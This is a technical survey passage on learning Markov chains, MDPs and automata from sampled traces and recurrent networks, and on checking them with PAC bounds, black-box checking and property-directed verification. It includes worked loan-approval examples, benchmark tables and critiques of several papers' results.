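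Testing replaces the equivalence query. As *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) explains, the tester tries a finite set of sequences, returns any disagreement as a counterexample, and otherwise treats the answer as yes. That answer may be wrong, because tests can easily miss a combination-lock fault of the kind Peled and colleagues described.

A larger alphabet also means more queries, because L* has to try each possible next symbol from every state. The three actions of a loan process require only three queries per state, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words requires 50,000 before L* tests any longer continuation.

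### Systems that respond to inputs

To learn an MDP, the algorithm has to separate the user's inputs from the system's responses. Mao and colleagues extended the merging method to MDPs in 2012 with IOAlergia. Its traces alternate between inputs and outputs, and its compatibility test compares the outputs separately for each input. Whoever collects the traces must keep trying every input, because the algorithm cannot estimate the effect of an untried input. If the system refuses an input, the trace records an error, which helps the algorithm distinguish states that accept different inputs.

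In a 2016 paper, Mao and colleagues tested IOAlergia on a simulated slot machine with 103 states, using 61 properties with known answers. They compared the learned model with the unmerged prefix tree, which amounts to using the samples directly. With 20,000 observations, the tree wrongly gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1 for 12 properties, and the learned model did so for 4. With a million, the tree still made this error for 2 properties and the learned model for none. The tree had the most difficulty with properties whose true probabilities were between 0.002 and 0.03, which it put at 0. The learned model came close to the true values because merging lets it combine parts of different runs into sequences that no single run contained.

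The same generalisation also causes overestimates. Some events that could never happen received probabilities between 0.001 and 0.01. On a larger version of the machine, both methods estimated that the player could make a game last at least nine steps with probability above 0.9, when the highest achievable probability was 0.5. This is probably because taking the maximum over the player's choices favours those that happened to succeed unusually often in the sample.

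A model with slightly too many states had a lower error than one with too few. The prefix tree built from a million observations had 47,564 nodes and an average error of 0.012 on a measure that compares probability distributions. One setting of the merging parameter reduced the tree to 133 states and the error to 0.0048. A setting that merged more gave 80 states and an error of 0.013, about the same as the tree's.

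*L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) adapts L* to MDPs. Its example is a faulty coffee machine that, after a coin and a press of the button, produces coffee with probability 0.8 and resets itself with probability 0.2. Each entry in the table is therefore a probability distribution over outputs instead of a yes or no. An idealised version of the algorithm obtains these distributions exactly, while the practical version estimates them by repeating each test many times. In the paper's experiments, the practical version learned more accurate models than IOAlergia from about the same amount of data, because it could direct its tests to parts of the system it had not yet covered well.

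### Where a neural network's states come from

All these methods need traces made of a limited set of symbols, but a neural network's inputs and internal values are long lists of numbers. The simplest way to turn these numbers into symbols is to bin the input features. An analyst might divide age and income into four bands each and treat each combination as a state. These states have a plain meaning, so a model checker can test, for example, whether applicants over 60 with low incomes have a lower chance of approval. It can do this only if the states include age, and it cannot detect differences within a band.

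The number of states grows quickly as features are added. Eight features with four bands each give 65,536 states. Estimating a transition from every state, at 738 visits each, would take about 48 million visits even if applicants were spread evenly across the states. Real applicants are not, so some states would have almost no data.

States can also come from the network's hidden activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In a recurrent network, these include the vector that carries information from one step to the next. The k-means algorithm sorts such vectors into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The analyst then replaces each vector with its cluster's number and counts the transitions between clusters. With 50 clusters, 738 visits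 to each is only 36,900 visits in total.

However, this method needs access to the inside of the network. The clusters also have no obvious meaning, so the analyst must label them, for example with the network's current output, before writing useful formulas about them. K-means groups vectors by distance, not by what the network will do next, so it may put two vectors that lead to opposite decisions in the same cluster. This is the same mistake as merging first and second reviews.

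Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav dealt with this problem by combining L* with a division of the network's hidden vectors into regions. The network answers membership queries. For equivalence queries, their method compares the automaton from L* with a second automaton whose states are the regions. If the two disagree on a sequence, the method runs the network on it. If the network's output differs from that of the L* automaton, the sequence is a counterexample and L* continues. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, and the method splits one of them. Agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network, because both are approximations.

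The search for counterexamples can be useful even if the final automaton is imperfect. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no errors on its training or test data. Their method still found short, invalid strings that the network accepted.

An auditor without access to the hidden vectors has to rely on tests. In *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, Muškardin (2024) learned automata from recurrent networks in this black-box way, including networks trained on balanced parentheses. No finite automaton can recognise balanced parentheses at every depth of nesting, because it would need another state for each level. The learned automaton can therefore be right only up to some depth, and model checking it cannot show how the network handles deeper nesting.

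## When does a result about the learned model hold for the real system?

A model checker's answer holds for the real system if the learned transition probabilities are close enough to the true ones and the chosen states form a Markov chain. Enough data can ensure that the probabilities are close, and the amount needed depends on the structure of the chain. However, collecting more data cannot make the chosen states form a Markov chain if they don't already.

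### How small errors grow

Suppose a lender's system keeps an application in review with probability 0.98 at each step, approves it with probability 0.012 and rejects it with probability 0.008. The probability of eventual approval is 0.012 / 0.02 = 0.60. If the learned model puts the per-step approval probability 0.005 too low and the rejection probability 0.005 too high, the result is 0.007 / 0.02 = 0.35. An error of half a percentage point per step produces an error of 25 points in the final result because the average application goes through 50 steps and the error applies at each one.

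Hoeffding's inequality requires 73,778 reviews, or about 1,476 applications, to estimate one of these transition probabilities to within 0.005 with 95 per cent confidence. Counting the approvals among 1,476 applications gives the answer to within 0.035. The guarantee for transitions is so much weaker mainly because Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds for small probabilities. From the same data, a Clopper-Pearson interval around 0.012 extends only about 0.0008 each way, which grows to an error of about 0.04 in the answer. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, found that sharper intervals, combined with knowledge of the model's structure, cut the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100.

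There is no general limit on how much a small error in the learned transition probabilities can grow in the model-checking result. Suppose that at each step the chain approves with probability 0.001, rejects with probability 0.001 and otherwise continues. The probability of eventual approval is 0.5, but shifting 0.001 from one outcome to the other would change it to 0 or 1. A useful guarantee therefore has to account for how quickly the chain reaches a decision.

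### Bounds for one property and for a whole logic

*Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of observations that guarantees a small error in the final answer. The result assumes that the system is itself a finite Markov chain, and that the observer can see its states and reset it but does not know its transition probabilities.

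Bazille and colleagues start with a "time-to-failure" property, the probability that a system reaches a failure state before it returns to its starting state. Engineers use this probability to calculate the mean time between failures. Each sampled trace ends when the system either returns or fails, and the learner sets each transition probability to its observed frequency. Bazille and colleagues prove that the learned chain's probability of failure then equals the share of traces that ended in failure, just as the chain built from 81 loan applications reproduced the observed 54 approvals. For this property, the chain is therefore exactly as accurate as direct sampling.

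Their learner stops after n traces, once

n ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ) · [¼ − (|½ − p| − ⅔ε)²]

where p is the observed share of failures. When p is near ½ this is almost the same as Hoeffding's number, and when p is near 0 or 1 it is much smaller. There are doubts about this rule. Meggendorfer and colleagues write that it is unclear how the rule follows from the earlier literature and whether it is correct. The experiments also report 506 samples for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, although the printed formula never gives fewer than 1,007 at those settings. An auditor can avoid the problem by fixing the sample at Hoeffding's 38,005 traces, because the match between the chain and the observed share does not depend on the stopping rule.

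The second result covers every CTL formula, including those written after the learner has collected its data. It bounds the error in the probability that a run satisfies a formula such as "stay in set S₁ until reaching set S₂", where CTL formulas define the two sets. Whether a state satisfies a CTL formula such as EF approved depends only on which transitions exist, so the learner must be given the possible transitions in advance. The result does not extend to PCTL, because PCTL formulas compare probabilities with thresholds. If the true approval probability is exactly 0.6, any underestimate turns P≥0.6 [F approved] from true to false.

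The learner records a run until some state appears for the second time, then resets the system. From the pooled counts it estimates each transition with Laplace smoothing, applied only to possible transitions. The number of imaginary observations added to each transition out of state i is

αᵢ = Nᵢ² · ε / (10 · kᵢ² · maxⱼ Nᵢⱼ)

where Nᵢ and Nᵢⱼ are the same transition counts as before and kᵢ is the number of possible next states. This keeps the distortion from smoothing to a tenth of the allowed statistical error. For the earlier sample of 100 loan reviews with four possible outcomes, and ε = 0.1, it adds about 0.12 observations per outcome, so the unseen withdrawal gets a probability of about 0.001.

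The learner then computes the chain's *conditioning*. For a target state, consider every state from which a run could still reach the target. The conditioning is the lowest probability, over all these states, that the run settles the question within ℓ steps, either by reaching the target or by moving somewhere from which it never can. If the learned and true probabilities out of each state differ by at most η in total, then

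error in the answer < ℓ · η / conditioning

The bound holds because, in each block of ℓ steps, the two chains drift apart by at most ℓη, and the share of undecided runs that reach a decision is at least the conditioning. Adding up the drift over the shrinking number of undecided runs gives a geometric series that sums to ℓη divided by the conditioning. In the slow loan chain, ℓ is 1, the conditioning is 0.02 and η is 0.01, so the bound is 0.5, twice the actual error of 0.25.

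Sampling continues until the bound is small enough. The number of visits each state needs grows with the square of ℓ divided by the conditioning, so slow chains need many samples. For the slow loan chain with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the rule requires about 177,000 reviews, or about 3,500 applications. Estimating the approval probability directly to the same precision requires 185 applications.

Bazille and colleagues tested both learners on five small systems with the same ε and δ:

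| System | States | Transitions | Steps observed, one property | Steps observed, all of CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 191 | 1,463 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 991 | 4,159 |
| 3 | 30 | 900 | 2,753 | 8,404 |
| 4 | 64 | 204 | 1,386 | 1,872,863 |
| 5 | 200 | 40,000 | 18,335 | 79,823 |

Covering all of CTL took three to eight times as many observations in four of the systems, which is a small increase for being able to check an unlimited number of properties. System 4 models nine components that fail and are repaired. Some CTL formulas describe what happens after all nine have failed, so the learner had to observe that very rare state many times.

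The figure for System 5 looks too low. The theorem requires the sum of the errors out of each state to be at most η, but the sampling rule limits the error of each transition separately. When a state has two possible successors, the bound is loose enough to cover the difference. In System 5, each of the 200 states has 200 possible successors and received about 400 visits, so a typical successor appeared only about twice. The errors out of a state would then usually add up to more than 0.5. Meeting the requirement using a standard inequality for the summed error would take about 29,000 visits per state. The paper checked its error rate only on the two three-state systems, where the time-to-failure estimate was within 0.1 of the truth in 999 and 995 of 1,000 repetitions.

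For single properties, Bazille and colleagues also handled benchmark models with up to 1.7 quadrillion states, using at most about 38,000 samples. A competing test needed only 219 to about 1,100 samples on the six of the nine models where it finished, but it gave only a yes-or-no answer. It ran out of time or memory on the other three.

### Why no sample covers all of LTL

Bazille and colleagues prove that no learning process can give the same guarantee for every LTL formula. They adapt an argument from *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2016). Suppose a system prints "a" or "b" at each step with equal probability, and the learned chain gives "b" a probability of 0.51. The property "at most 50,500 of the first 100,000 symbols are b" has a probability of about 0.999 in the system and 0.001 in the chain. LTL can express this property with "next", "and"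 and "or", although the formula would be enormous. If the chain is more accurate, there is still a formula whose probability it gets badly wrong, but that formula is longer. CTL avoids the problem because its path formulas cannot count in this way.

Auditors are unlikely to care about formulas that large, which makes the result less damaging. Daca and colleagues show that sampling can estimate the largest difference between two chains in the probability of a property if the properties are given by automata with a fixed maximum number of states, or if they concern only what eventually holds forever or keeps recurring. Estimation is also possible if all transition probabilities have, say, two decimal places, because rounding the estimated probabilities then recovers the chain exactly.

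Knowing the smallest transition probability is enough to check a single LTL formula chosen in advance. In *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) use the fact that every run of a finite Markov chain ends up in a set of states that it never leaves. Their algorithm estimates whether each run has reached such a set. If no transition has a probability below 0.01 and a run has left each of two states 500 times without leaving the pair, the chance that it has missed an exit is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 per cent. The algorithm requires more visits each time a new candidate set appears, because a run may pass through many sets that it later leaves. If the smallest probability were one in a million, reaching 99 per cent confidence would take about 4.6 million visits to each state.

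*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) replaces the smallest probability with a "recurrence time", the number of steps after which a run has very probably visited every state in its final set twice. An auditor who knows this time for a Markov chain can run the system for that long, see which states recur, and count the runs that satisfy the formula. The smallest transition probability gives an upper limit on the recurrence time, but this limit is often too large to be useful. With ten states, a smallest probability of 0.01 and a 5 per cent error, it exceeds 10²¹ steps.

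### When the states do not form a Markov chain

All these guarantees assume the Markov property. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) defines this as the requirement that the probability of the next value given the current one equals its probability given the whole history. The states an analyst builds from a neural network's hidden activations may not have this property, and at least one method for verifying the fairness of neural networks relies on the bounds of Bazille and colleagues.

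Suppose a network approves every applicant from group A and rejects every applicant from group B, and the two groups are the same size. The analyst records each applicant's group, the cluster of the hidden activations, and the decision. The clustering is so coarse that all applicants fall into one cluster, h. The traces are "A, h, approved" and "B, h, rejected", in equal numbers. Half of the transitions out of h lead to approval, so the learned chain gives both groups an approval probability of 0.5, and a model checker would report perfect demographic parity. The true probabilities are 1 for group A and 0 for group B.

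More samples only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. After a million runs, the formulas above would give this answer a tiny error bound, because they measure the distance to a Markov chain that does not describe the network. Sorting the first 20 traces by group, however, would be enough to reveal the discrimination.

Adding a second cluster may not help much. Suppose 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B fall into the first cluster, and the rest fall into the second. The learned approval probabilities are then 0.52 and 0.48, a gap of 0.04, when the network's actual gap is 1. With other figures, the chain can have a gap where the network has none.

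The direct remedy is to make the states finer by recording the group in each one, so that h becomes "h, group A" and "h, group B". The learned chain then gives the correct values, 1 and 0. However, each group now needs its own data, and the analyst must know which facts to record. If every state recorded the complete history, the chain would be the raw prefix tree again. For a question that complete runs can settle, it would then add nothing beyond what counting those runs provides.

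An interval model gives each transition a confidence interval instead of a single probability, and the model checker computes the lowest and highest answers that the intervals allow. In the slow loan chain, intervals of 0.005 either side of the true approval and rejection probabilities give an approval probability between 0.35 and 0.85, which shows how much the error grows. In the network example, though, the interval would shrink around 0.5 as data accumulated. Kueffner and colleagues note that an analyst can widen the intervals to allow for the error that merging states introduces, but this requires a limit on that error. Here the only safe interval for approval from h runs from 0 to 1, which gives no information.

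**Tests of the Markov assumption.** The analyst can test whether the next step after h depends on where the run came from, as it obviously does in the example. But a test detects only the kind of memory it is designed to detect. Suppose every run passed through two coarse clusters in a row, h₁ and then h₂. A test that looked one state further back would detect no dependence, because every run at h₂ came from h₁ and every run at h₁ goes on to h₂. The analyst would have to look at the state before h₁ to identify the run's group. A simpler safeguard, whenever a finite run can settle the property, is to estimate it directly from fresh traces and compare the estimate with the result computed from the chain.

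### Learning against sampling for equal time

Wang and colleagues compared learning with sampling for equal time on six systems from PRISM's benchmark suite and a set of randomly generated chains. They measured error as a share of the true probability. The learners were AAlergia and their own genetic algorithm, and PRISM's simulator did the sampling. The genetic algorithm was more accurate than AAlergia on most systems, especially when given 20 or 30 minutes, but neither matched sampling overall. Learning worked well on some small systems, including random chains with eight states. On some systems the learned answer fluctuated as the data grew, so a user would not know which answer to trust or when to stop.

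Three of the six benchmarks are missing from the accuracy comparison. A leader election protocol gave the misleading smooth curve described earlier. In a retransmission protocol, the event of interest was so rare that the learned chains gave it probability 0, and sampling failed too. A contract-signing protocol had dozens of integer variables in its state, and learning would have taken days. Wang and colleagues reduced this to seconds by simplifying the traces first, but they had no general way to find the right simplification.

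These results are compatible with those of Bazille and colleagues, whose chain matched direct sampling exactly. Their learner was given the correct states, whereas AAlergia and the genetic algorithm also had to infer the states, which takes time and introduces mistakes. The comparison also favours sampling because PRISM simulates a small written model very quickly, while each run of a large neural network or a physical machine may take a lot of time or money. If the number of runs were limited instead of the time, learning would do less badly compared with sampling.

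Wang and colleagues also tried learning from a single long run, for cases where repeated sampling is impractical, using simulated gene networks. They judged the learned chains reasonably precise because the mean squared error in the long-run probabilities was below 0.000004. For a network with 1,024 states and 20,000 observations, the error was 0.000000047, or a typical error of about 0.0002 per state. That is more than a fifth of the average state's probability, which is about 0.001.

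A learned model gives reliable answers to questions with no time limit only if the analyst knows which transitions exist or has a lower bound on their probabilities, because a transition that never appeared in the samples may still be possible. With such a lower bound, the 2015 algorithm of Daca and colleagues answers the same questions from sampled runs alone. The usual argument for learned models, that they answer questions sampling cannot, especially those with no time limit, is therefore only partly right.

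The reply is stronger for diagnostic questions. In the first loan example, one group's approval probability was 0.625 and the other's was 0.5. An auditor might ask what would happen if only the second group's returning applications had the first group's approval probability. The chain gives 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.525, so this change would close only a fifth of the gap. No recorded run shows this, because the lender never worked that way. The answer assumes that the change would leave the rest of the chain as it was, and that the chain has the right states.

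### Rare modes that no sample contains

A system may behave normally in almost every run but quite differently in a rare situation. If that situation arises in a share r of runs, N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies the consequences for "code world models", which are programs that a language model writes to imitate an environment. A planner can then search for good actions in the program before acting. The pipeline accepts a program if it reproduces the sampled transitions.

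If the samples miss a rare mode of behaviour, a program that omits the mode but is otherwise correct fits them as well as a fully correct program does. No score computed only on the sampled inputs can distinguish the two, whatever the learning method. The same is true of a learned Markov chain. Testing the model on fresh runs can reveal the omission only if those runs contain the mode. If each run has probability r of containing the mode and all runs are independent, the chance that 40 learning runs and 40 acceptance runs all miss it is (1 − r)⁸⁰.

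In one experiment, a cart could collect a small reward on the left or a large one on the right, but a wall blocked the way to the large one. With the wall in its most distant position, only 0.24 per cent of random runs touched it. At that rate, the probability that no run touches the wall is 0.91 for 40 runs and 0.83 for 80. A planner using a model without the wall drove the cart into the wall in every episode and lost nearly all the return it could have earned.

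Models from the GPT-5 series wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts when the samples included contact with a wall or a similar one-dimensional stop. None of 156 attempts recovered the rule when the hidden mode was a two-dimensional region, even though the samples contained evidence of it. Sampling a rare mode is therefore necessary for learning its rule, but not always sufficient.

Direct sampling misses the same events, but the remaining uncertainty can be calculated from the number of runs. Forty runs without contact are compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a contact rate of up to 7.2 per cent. A chain built from plain frequencies gives contact a probability of zero, with no indication of this uncertainty. The risk is greater when the model includes choices, because the search for the best actions can lead to the places where the model is wrong. In the cart experiment, only 1.9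 per cent of the misled planner's queries fell in the region where the acceptance test was guaranteed to catch the error.

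## How are the three parts arranged in a working verifier?

In the simplest design, the verifier samples the system, learns a model and model checks it, once each and in that order. Other designs test the model checker's answer on the real system and return any disagreement to the learner. When the planner drove its cart into a wall that was missing from its model, for example, the failed run contained the information that the model lacked.

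### The one-way pipeline

In a one-way pipeline, the sampler passes traces to the learner, the learner passes a model to the model checker, and the model checker gives a verdict, which ends the process. Analysts use this design when they run AAlergia and then PRISM, or when they extract an automaton from a recurrent network with L* and then check it.

A pass means that the learned model satisfies the property. *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) shows what this implies for a network that accepts or rejects sequences. Suppose that, with confidence 1 − δ, the learned automaton disagrees with the network on at most a share ε of random sequences. If the automaton accepts no forbidden sequence, it disagrees with the network on every forbidden sequence that the network accepts. So, with the same confidence, the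 probability that a random sequence is forbidden but accepted by the network is at most ε.

The analyst learns less from a fail. The automaton accepts some forbidden sequences, but these may all be among the small share of sequences that it misclassifies. In that case the counterexample is spurious, meaning the learned model allows it but the system does not.

Mayr and colleagues saw this happen with a network trained on 200,000 action sequences from a model of a car's cruise controller. The network classified 99.91 per cent of test sequences correctly. The requirement allowed a brake action only after an accelerator action, with no other braking in between. With ε and δ both at 0.01, four of five attempts to extract an automaton finished within 200 seconds, and three of the four automata violated the requirement. The network rejected every counterexample. The researchers then generated two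 million more sequences for each failing automaton and found none that confirmed the violation.

The automata reached their size limit before they matched the network, and their error bound averaged about 7 per cent instead of the 1 per cent requested. When more precision was requested, the bound averaged 23 per cent at ε = 0.001, and no attempt finished in time at ε = 0.0001.

### Black-box checking

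Black-box checking runs the model checker on every intermediate automaton instead of only the last one. In the earlier loan example, L* needed the counterexample "approve, request" to improve on its one-state automaton. Here the model checker supplies that counterexample, because the one-state automaton breaks the rule that nothing may follow a decision.

The verifier then runs "approve, request" on the lender's system. If the system processes the request, the verifier has found a real violation. If the system refuses it, the counterexample is spurious, and L* uses it to build a better automaton. Checking the property thus directs the learner towards behaviour that affects the verdict.

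When the automaton satisfies the property, a testing program compares it with the system on further sequences. Any mismatch goes to the learner and starts another round. If the tests find no mismatch, the verifier stops and reports that it found no violation.

A fail verdict on a deterministic system is certain, because the system itself has produced the violation. A pass verdict can be given an error probability only if the tests are a random sample from a stated distribution.

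Pellen and colleagues measured how much effort the loop saves on 77 systems, all conventional software. The systems were implementations of the Bluetooth Low Energy, SSH and DTLS communication protocols, and industrial controllers from the RERS 2019 verification challenge. Together they violated 310 properties. The researchers repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds.

Learning the complete system and checking only the final automaton was also possible for 118 of the violations. Black-box checking found these with an average of 3 per cent of the queries that complete learning needed, and never more than 53 per cent. Across all the violations it found, the automaton had an average of 17 states when it revealed the violation, while the systems averaged 210. One controller had 3,966 states, but automata with about 14 states were enough to show that it violated five of its 17 properties.

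The savings mostly disappear when there is no violation to find. For systems that satisfied at least one property, black-box checking needed on average 92 per cent of the queries of complete learning before it could stop. Even this figure excludes the last round of tests, which Pellen and colleagues skipped whenever the automaton already matched the system. They could tell that it matched only because they had the correct answer.

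In the headline result for the industrial controllers, black-box checking found 96 per cent of their violations. This figure appears to count a violation as found if any of the 50 repetitions found it. An average repetition found 278 of the 310 violations across all benchmarks, including all 128 outside the controller benchmarks. It therefore found 150 of the controllers' 182 violations, or 82 per cent.

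Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with a tester that derives its tests from the specification and learns no automaton. Black-box checking found all 48 violations, while the tester found 32 with ten times the budget. The choice of violations favoured black-box checking, because the researchers picked ones it was known to find with moderate effort. On the 32 that both methods found, though, black-box checking needed on average only 6 per cent as many steps as the tester. The tester reliably found violations that take a few steps to reach but found deeper ones only occasionally.

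One small addition to the loop is a monitor that checks every sequence the verifier runs, including those the learner runs to build its model, and reports any violation at once. With the monitor, black-box checking needed on average 79 per cent as many queries as without it.

These results may not carry over to neural networks. Pellen and colleagues estimated that experiments on the real implementations would take decades, so they simulated each system from an automaton that an earlier project had learned. Every system was therefore deterministic and finite-state, so a correct automaton existed. Such an automaton might not exist for a recurrent network.

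### Property-directed verification

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) adapted the loop to trained networks, and *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) extended the work. The network reads a sequence of symbols and accepts or rejects it. The specification is a finite automaton that accepts every permitted sequence, and the verifier has to establish that the network accepts no others. For example, a network that recognises valid XML documents should never accept a document in which an opening tag has no later closing tag.

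L* queries the network and proposes an automaton. The model checker then looks for a sequence that this automaton accepts and the specification forbids. If it finds one, the verifier runs the network on that sequence. If the network also accepts it, the fault is real. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier returns it to L*.

If the model checker finds no counterexample, the verifier moves to statistical model checking. It draws random sequences and checks that the learned automaton accepts every one that the network accepts. If it finds an exception, it returns the sequence to L* for another round of learning. Otherwise, it reports a pass. The model checker has already established that the automaton rejects every forbidden sequence, so any that the network accepts would be an exception. Because the sample contains no exceptions, the probability of drawing such a sequence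 is below ε, with confidence 1 − γ.

The test is less demanding than an equivalence query. The learned automaton may accept far more than the network does, as long as the specification allows everything it accepts. A small automaton can therefore be enough for a pass, although the loop is not guaranteed to stop.

After n earlier tests of this kind, the next one requires

(1/ε) · (ln(1/γ) + (n + 1) · ln 2)

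random sequences. The term with n halves the allowed failure probability at each round, which keeps the total within γ despite the repeated looks at the data. With ε and γ both at 0.0005, the first test takes about 16,600 sequences.

By default, the verifier builds a random sequence by choosing each symbol with equal probability and stopping with a fixed probability at each step. Very few strings of random tags resemble XML documents, so a pass based on such strings is weak evidence of how the network treats real documents.

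#### Comparison with sampling and with the one-way pipeline

To compare the methods, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated random automata with up to 30 states and five symbols. They trained a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a common kind of recurrent network, to imitate each one, and kept only networks that were more than 95 per cent accurate on their training data. They made the specifications by changing some of the rejecting states in the same automata to accepting states, so each specification permitted everything the network should have learned to accept, and more. This produced 30 networks and 138 specifications.

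| Method | Mean time | Specifications with a fault found | Mean length of counterexample | Mean number of sequences run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling alone | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| One-way pipeline | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Property-directed verification clearly outperformed the one-way pipeline. Its final automata averaged 26 states, compared with 319 for the pipeline, and most of the pipeline's work went into details that did not affect the property being checked.

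The comparison with sampling is less clear. Sampling found faults in 13 more cases, and its longer running time may largely reflect how the researchers set it up. As they describe it, the method must check 16.6 million sequences, the number given by Hoeffding's bound at these settings, before it can report a pass. About 15,200 sequences without a violation would justify the same conclusion. If the 16 cases where sampling found no fault all ran until the ten-minute limit, they account for 70 of the 92 seconds in its average running time, and the cases with a fault averaged only about 25 seconds.

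The learned automaton has a clearer advantage in explaining faults. In one case the verifier found that a network wrongly accepted the sequence "abcee". In the learned automaton, the symbols "abce" formed a loop, which suggested that repeating them would produce more faults. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested sequences of 1 to 100 repetitions of "abce" followed by a single "e", and the network wrongly accepted all 100.

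They then automated the search. For each counterexample, a program looks for loops in the automaton along the counterexample's path and repeats each loop up to 100 times. It reports a "faulty flow" if more than 20 of the resulting sequences are violations. It found one for 81 of the 109 counterexamples. Sampling alone would have produced isolated sequences, averaging 111 symbols, without showing what they had in common.

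The number of faults found also depends on how the verifier draws its random sequences. In a separate comparison with a limit of five minutes per case, the verifier found 94 faults with sequences of uniformly random symbols, 109 with sequences generated from the current learned automaton, and 30 with a search guided by the network's own scores. However, the distribution of sequences drawn from the learned automaton changes whenever the automaton does, so the ε in the guarantee no longer refers to one fixed population of inputs. This makes a pass less useful under that setting than under the other two, even though it finds the most faults.

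Khmelnitsky and colleagues also tested whether small changes to a sequence could alter a network's decision. They used sequences of about 50 to 500 symbols and allowed up to five changes. On two simple languages, property-directed verification took 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 24.0 seconds for sampling from the altered sequences. Sampling was faster for short sequences, where it could cover most of the possible changes. Every network passed under every method, so the experiment compares only the methods' speed.

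### Learning only the violations

In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020) removed the separate model checker. Their learner builds an automaton only for the violations, which are the sequences that the network accepts and the property forbids. To answer a membership query, the verifier runs the network on the sequence and evaluates the property on it. It answers "yes" only if the sequence is a violation.

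Every "yes" is therefore a real violation. If the learned automaton accepts any sequence, at least one query received a "yes", so the fail verdict is certain. The automaton generalises from the violations found, so the other sequences it accepts are only probable violations. If the automaton is empty and a test on random sequences finds no violation, the result is a PAC pass, meaning that, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a random sequence is a violation is at most ε. If the random test finds a violation, learning repeats until the automaton passes the test or reaches a size limit.

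The property can be any program that accepts or rejects a finished sequence. It can count symbols, apply a grammar, or run a second network. Mayr and colleagues compared two networks by treating every disagreement between them as a violation. Both had passed a check against the same grammar, but the comparison showed they were not equivalent, partly because one rejected the empty sequence.

Mayr and colleagues tried the method on six networks with different tasks. Each range in their results below covers the mean times at different settings of ε and δ.

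| Network | Property | Result | Time to first violation | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses, one type | Accepts only balanced sequences | Pass | – | 0.006–1.4 s |
| Parentheses, two types | Accepts only balanced sequences | Fail, but not in every run | 5–90 s | 24–216 s |
| Cruise controller | Braking only after acceleration | Pass | – | 0.004–0.5 s |
| Online shop | No purchase with an empty cart | Fail | 0.7–3.9 s | 103–191 s |
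| Online shop | No two purchase clicks in a row | Fail | 37–81 s | 148–428 s |
| Classifier of computer logs | No log with an unfamiliar message type counts as normal | Fail | 1.3–5.6 s | 456–555 s |
| Classifier of computer logs | Normal logs contain two particular message types at most five times in total | Pass | – | 37–254 s |
| DNA classifier | Accepts only sequences with a TATA box, a short stretch made up mostly of A and T | Pass | – | 5–868 s |

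The researchers had planted the faults in the online shop by adding forbidden sequences to its training data, but they did not plant the fault in the log classifier. Its training data contained only normal logs, in which 13 of the 29 message types never appeared, so a log with one of those types should count as anomalous. The classifier had made no mistake of this kind on a test set of 33,600 logs, but the verifier found one within seconds. The learned automaton showed that the classifier could miss an unfamiliar message among the first two entries.

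The method's speed depends on the verdict. It took well under a second on the cruise controller, which passed, while extracting an automaton for the whole network took more than a minute on average and produced false alarms. No attempt to extract an automaton for the DNA classifier finished. For the online shop, extracting an automaton for the whole network was faster, taking 8 to 36 seconds on average, while learning the violations took minutes. A set of violations can have a more complicated structure than the network's behaviour as a whole.

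When a system passes under this method, the guarantee comes from sampling alone. With ε and δ at 0.01, the DNA classifier passed after 600 random sequences produced no violation, but 459 would have given the same guarantee without learning an automaton. The automaton is useful only when there are violations to describe.

Such a pass can also be nearly automatic. The log classifier satisfied the property about two message types after at most 8,295 random logs. If each log contained ten messages chosen uniformly from 29 types, fewer than one log in 50,000 would be expected to have more than five messages of those two types. Almost any network would therefore pass the test, including one that labelled every log normal. Before relying on a pass, an auditor should check how often the random sequences could have revealed a violation.

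### Systems that respond at random

The loops described so far confirm a counterexample with a single run. This does not work if the system responds at random, because the verifier must then determine how likely the bad outcome is. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) introduces ProbBBC, which replaces each part of the loop with a probabilistic version.

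The learner uses Tappler and colleagues' adaptation of L* to build an MDP. PRISM then finds the scheduler that makes a given event most likely in this MDP and computes the event's probability under that scheduler. For a message server, the event might be a crash within 14 messages, and the scheduler would be a rule for choosing the messages.

ProbBBC next runs the scheduler on the real system, 5,000 times in the main experiments, and uses a t-test to compare the observed share of crashes with PRISM's figure. The scheduler needs the system's current state, which is hidden in a black box, so ProbBBC follows each run in the learned MDP and gives the scheduler the corresponding state from that model.

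If the two figures differ significantly, ProbBBC searches its recorded traces, shortest first, for a point where the frequency of the system's next output clearly differs from its probability in the learned MDP. It passes that trace to the learner and starts another round. If the figures agree, or no such trace exists, ProbBBC compares the system with the MDP on random inputs. It stops when this comparison also finds no difference.

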